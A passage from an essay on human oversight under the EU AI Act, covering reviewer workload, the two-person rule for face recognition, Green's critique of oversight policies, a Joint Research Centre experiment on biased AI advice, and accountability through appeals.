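Under this arrangement, a provider may design its screens for a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each case, while the deployer allows only two minutes. The provider could prevent this mismatch by stating in its instructions how many cases a person can review in a day. But it has a commercial reason not to, because a low limit would make its product look expensive to run.

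### Two people for face recognition

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that identifies people in a video by comparing their faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Statewatch's *Annex I* explains that the high-risk category excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, so the rule doesn't apply to unlocking a phone with a face.

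If each reviewer wrongly accepts half of the false matches, and their mistakes are independent, only a quarter will get past both. But two people looking at the same blurred photograph may well make the same mistake. If they always did, half would get through, the same as with one reviewer.

The word "separately" should at least prevent the second person from simply approving the first person's decision. However, a passage from the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the person operating the system to be one of the two. EU or national law can also waive the requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the waiver may remove the second check where a mistake would do the most harm.

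### Two hundred files a day

Suppose a benefits office buys an AI that scores applications and recommends whether to grant them. An officer reviews 200 files a day and makes the final decision on each. The office must train her, let her overrule the AI, and tell applicants that it uses AI. Article 26 sets no limit on her workload, no schedule of breaks and no minimum time per file.

If she works for seven hours without a pause, she has 126 seconds for each file. If a proper review takes ten minutes, she could do 42 a day, and the office would need five officers instead of one. Or she could glance at 176 files for a minute each and have time to review the other 24 properly. This might be sensible if she could reliably tell from the AI's scores which files were doubtful. If she couldn't, most of the AI's mistakes would be among the 176 files she had only glanced at.

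An applicant's lawyer could argue that 200 files a day is too many for effective oversight, or that "necessary support" includes enough time. The office could answer that it is free to organise its own resources. Both arguments are plausible, and the text doesn't settle them. Mitchell and colleagues object more generally that such rules list what overseers must do but barely address whether they realistically can. They recommend that deployers train overseers to recognise signs of fatigue, which the Act permits but doesn't specifically require.

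The office would also find it hard to prove that the reviews were real. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart only shows who is responsible for checking, and logs might show that she closed a file after two minutes but not that she read it.

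The number of times she overrules the AI is no better as proof, because it can be the same whether she chooses well or at random. Suppose the AI is wrong on 10 of the 200 files and she overrules it 10 times. If she picks the right files, no errors remain. If she picks at random, she will on average correct 0.5 errors and turn 9.5 right decisions into wrong ones, leaving 19 errors.

The office would learn more by having a colleague decide a random sample of files again without seeing the AI's score or the first decision. In a sample of 300, she should find about 15 errors if the officer catches none of the AI's mistakes, and about 3 if the officer catches eight in ten and adds none. At ten minutes a file, this would take her about seven working days. Neither article requires such a check. Without one, an inattentive officer could also keep the office from learning that its AI was harming people,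 and the office would then have no reason to suspend it.

Official guidance may fill some of these gaps. The 2026 regulation provides for Commission guidelines on applying both articles, and AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has a guideline organised around the paragraphs of Article 14. The delayed technical standards are mainly for providers, so they may cover screens and stop buttons in more detail than a deployer's staffing.

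The office already has to comply with an older law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. With some exceptions, it gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European data protection authorities have said that a decision falls outside this rule only if human involvement is meaningful and not "just a token gesture". An officer who approves everything may therefore leave the office in breach of the regulation.

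### Green's objection

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) reviewed 41 policy documents from around the world, including the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, fourteen emphasized human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input or oversight without defining it precisely. Green argues that all three approaches rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms well.

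Green cites evidence that people both trust algorithms too much and override them wrongly. Police in London judged matches from a live face recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule an algorithm's advice to release a defendant, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Judges may have reasons for detaining someone that a risk score doesn't include, so not every override is an error, but this wouldn't explain the racial difference. Green also cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. This shows that overseers can succeed in some conditions, which is a reason to test them in each new system.

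Green also argues that ineffective oversight can do harm by making a flawed system seem acceptable. The company behind COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, admitted that the algorithm could make mistakes and told staff to overrule it where appropriate. The Wisconsin Supreme Court also acknowledged the algorithm's imperfections, but allowed judges to consider its scores in sentencing if they used their discretion. If judges can't reliably tell which scores are wrong, their discretion offers defendants little protection. Green adds that vendors and agencies can then blame the person who made the final decision.

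He would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision, that it improves people's decisions, and that the proposed oversight works. The agency would have to publish this evidence, and could use the algorithm only after public review and democratic approval. A benefits office could start with old files whose correct outcome it knows, and compare the decisions of officers who see the AI's scores with those of officers who don't.

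This would put the burden of proof on the people who want the system, which seems right when a mistake can cost someone her income. But if the officers already make many mistakes on their own, applicants will suffer from those mistakes while the office gathers evidence about the AI. A trial on old files would also overstate how well officers do if they try harder because they know about the test.

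### The Commission's own experiment

In a 2023 experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers correct a discriminatory AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

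The researchers first had 528 other people add numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it. Each professional then saw twelve pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to. About a third decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from one that used both and strongly favoured men. The professionals knew which kind of AI they had, and earned more if the person they chose did more sums or repaid more.

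Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Without advice, they favoured women. Advice from the fair AI removed this preference but didn't reduce bias by nationality. With advice from the discriminatory AI, they favoured men and discriminated against Italians. The European Commission (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination".

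The professionals often rejected the AI's advice. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. A reminder about automation bias, as envisaged in Article 14, might have made them ignore the fair AI more, as well as the discriminatory one. The discriminatory AI influenced only a small share of their choices but still changed the outcome, so overseers can pass on a system's bias even when they reject much of its advice.

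However, nobody had asked the professionals to prevent discrimination, and they had a financial reason to tolerate it. The discriminatory AI also appeared to predict performance more accurately (about 91 per cent, compared with 84.5 per cent for the fair one), though the researchers didn't test either on a separate set of people. The experiment is therefore better evidence of whether people will correct a bias they know about than of whether they can detect a hidden one. Twelve choices are also too few to show how attentive an officer remains after two hundred files.

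Thirteen of the participants were interviewed afterwards, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of their own views about fairness. They also wanted feedback on whether their decisions had been right, and more guidance on when to overrule an AI. An employer can give an overseer formal authority to overrule the AI, as Article 26 requires, but she may not use it if she thinks her employer would prefer her to accept the AI's decisions.

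### Accountability and appeals

In *Better together*, Corrêa (2025) points out that reducing errors and bias is only one possible purpose of human oversight. Another is accountability, because the law assigns the task to a person. An applicant who loses her benefits can ask that person for reasons, and a court can question him. Accountability would matter even if he rarely caught the AI's mistakes.

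A person may also be more useful in an appeal than in routine review. Suppose the AI wrongly refuses 8 of the 200 applicants and wrongly accepts 2. If four of the wrongly refused applicants appeal, along with six who were correctly refused, the officer hearing the appeals will find an error in four of the ten cases, compared with one file in twenty during routine review. She has more reason to look closely, and the applicant can tell her what to look for, such as a payslip that the AI misread.

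But this doesn't help the other four applicants who were wrongly refused. Green objects that a right to human review puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom don't know about the right or can't afford to use it. Appeals also don't correct the two mistaken grants, since those applicants have no reason to complain.

Holding someone accountable for a mistake is fair only if they had a real chance to prevent it. In Tempe, Uber's test driver was the only person to face criminal charges, although the company had weakened several other protections. The AI Act offers some defence against blaming the individual alone, because Article 26 places its duties on the organisation rather than on the officer it appoints. If an officer misses an error because she had two minutes for the file, the organisation may have failed to give her the necessary support. To establish that,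 a regulator would have to decide how much time was enough, since the Act gives no figure.
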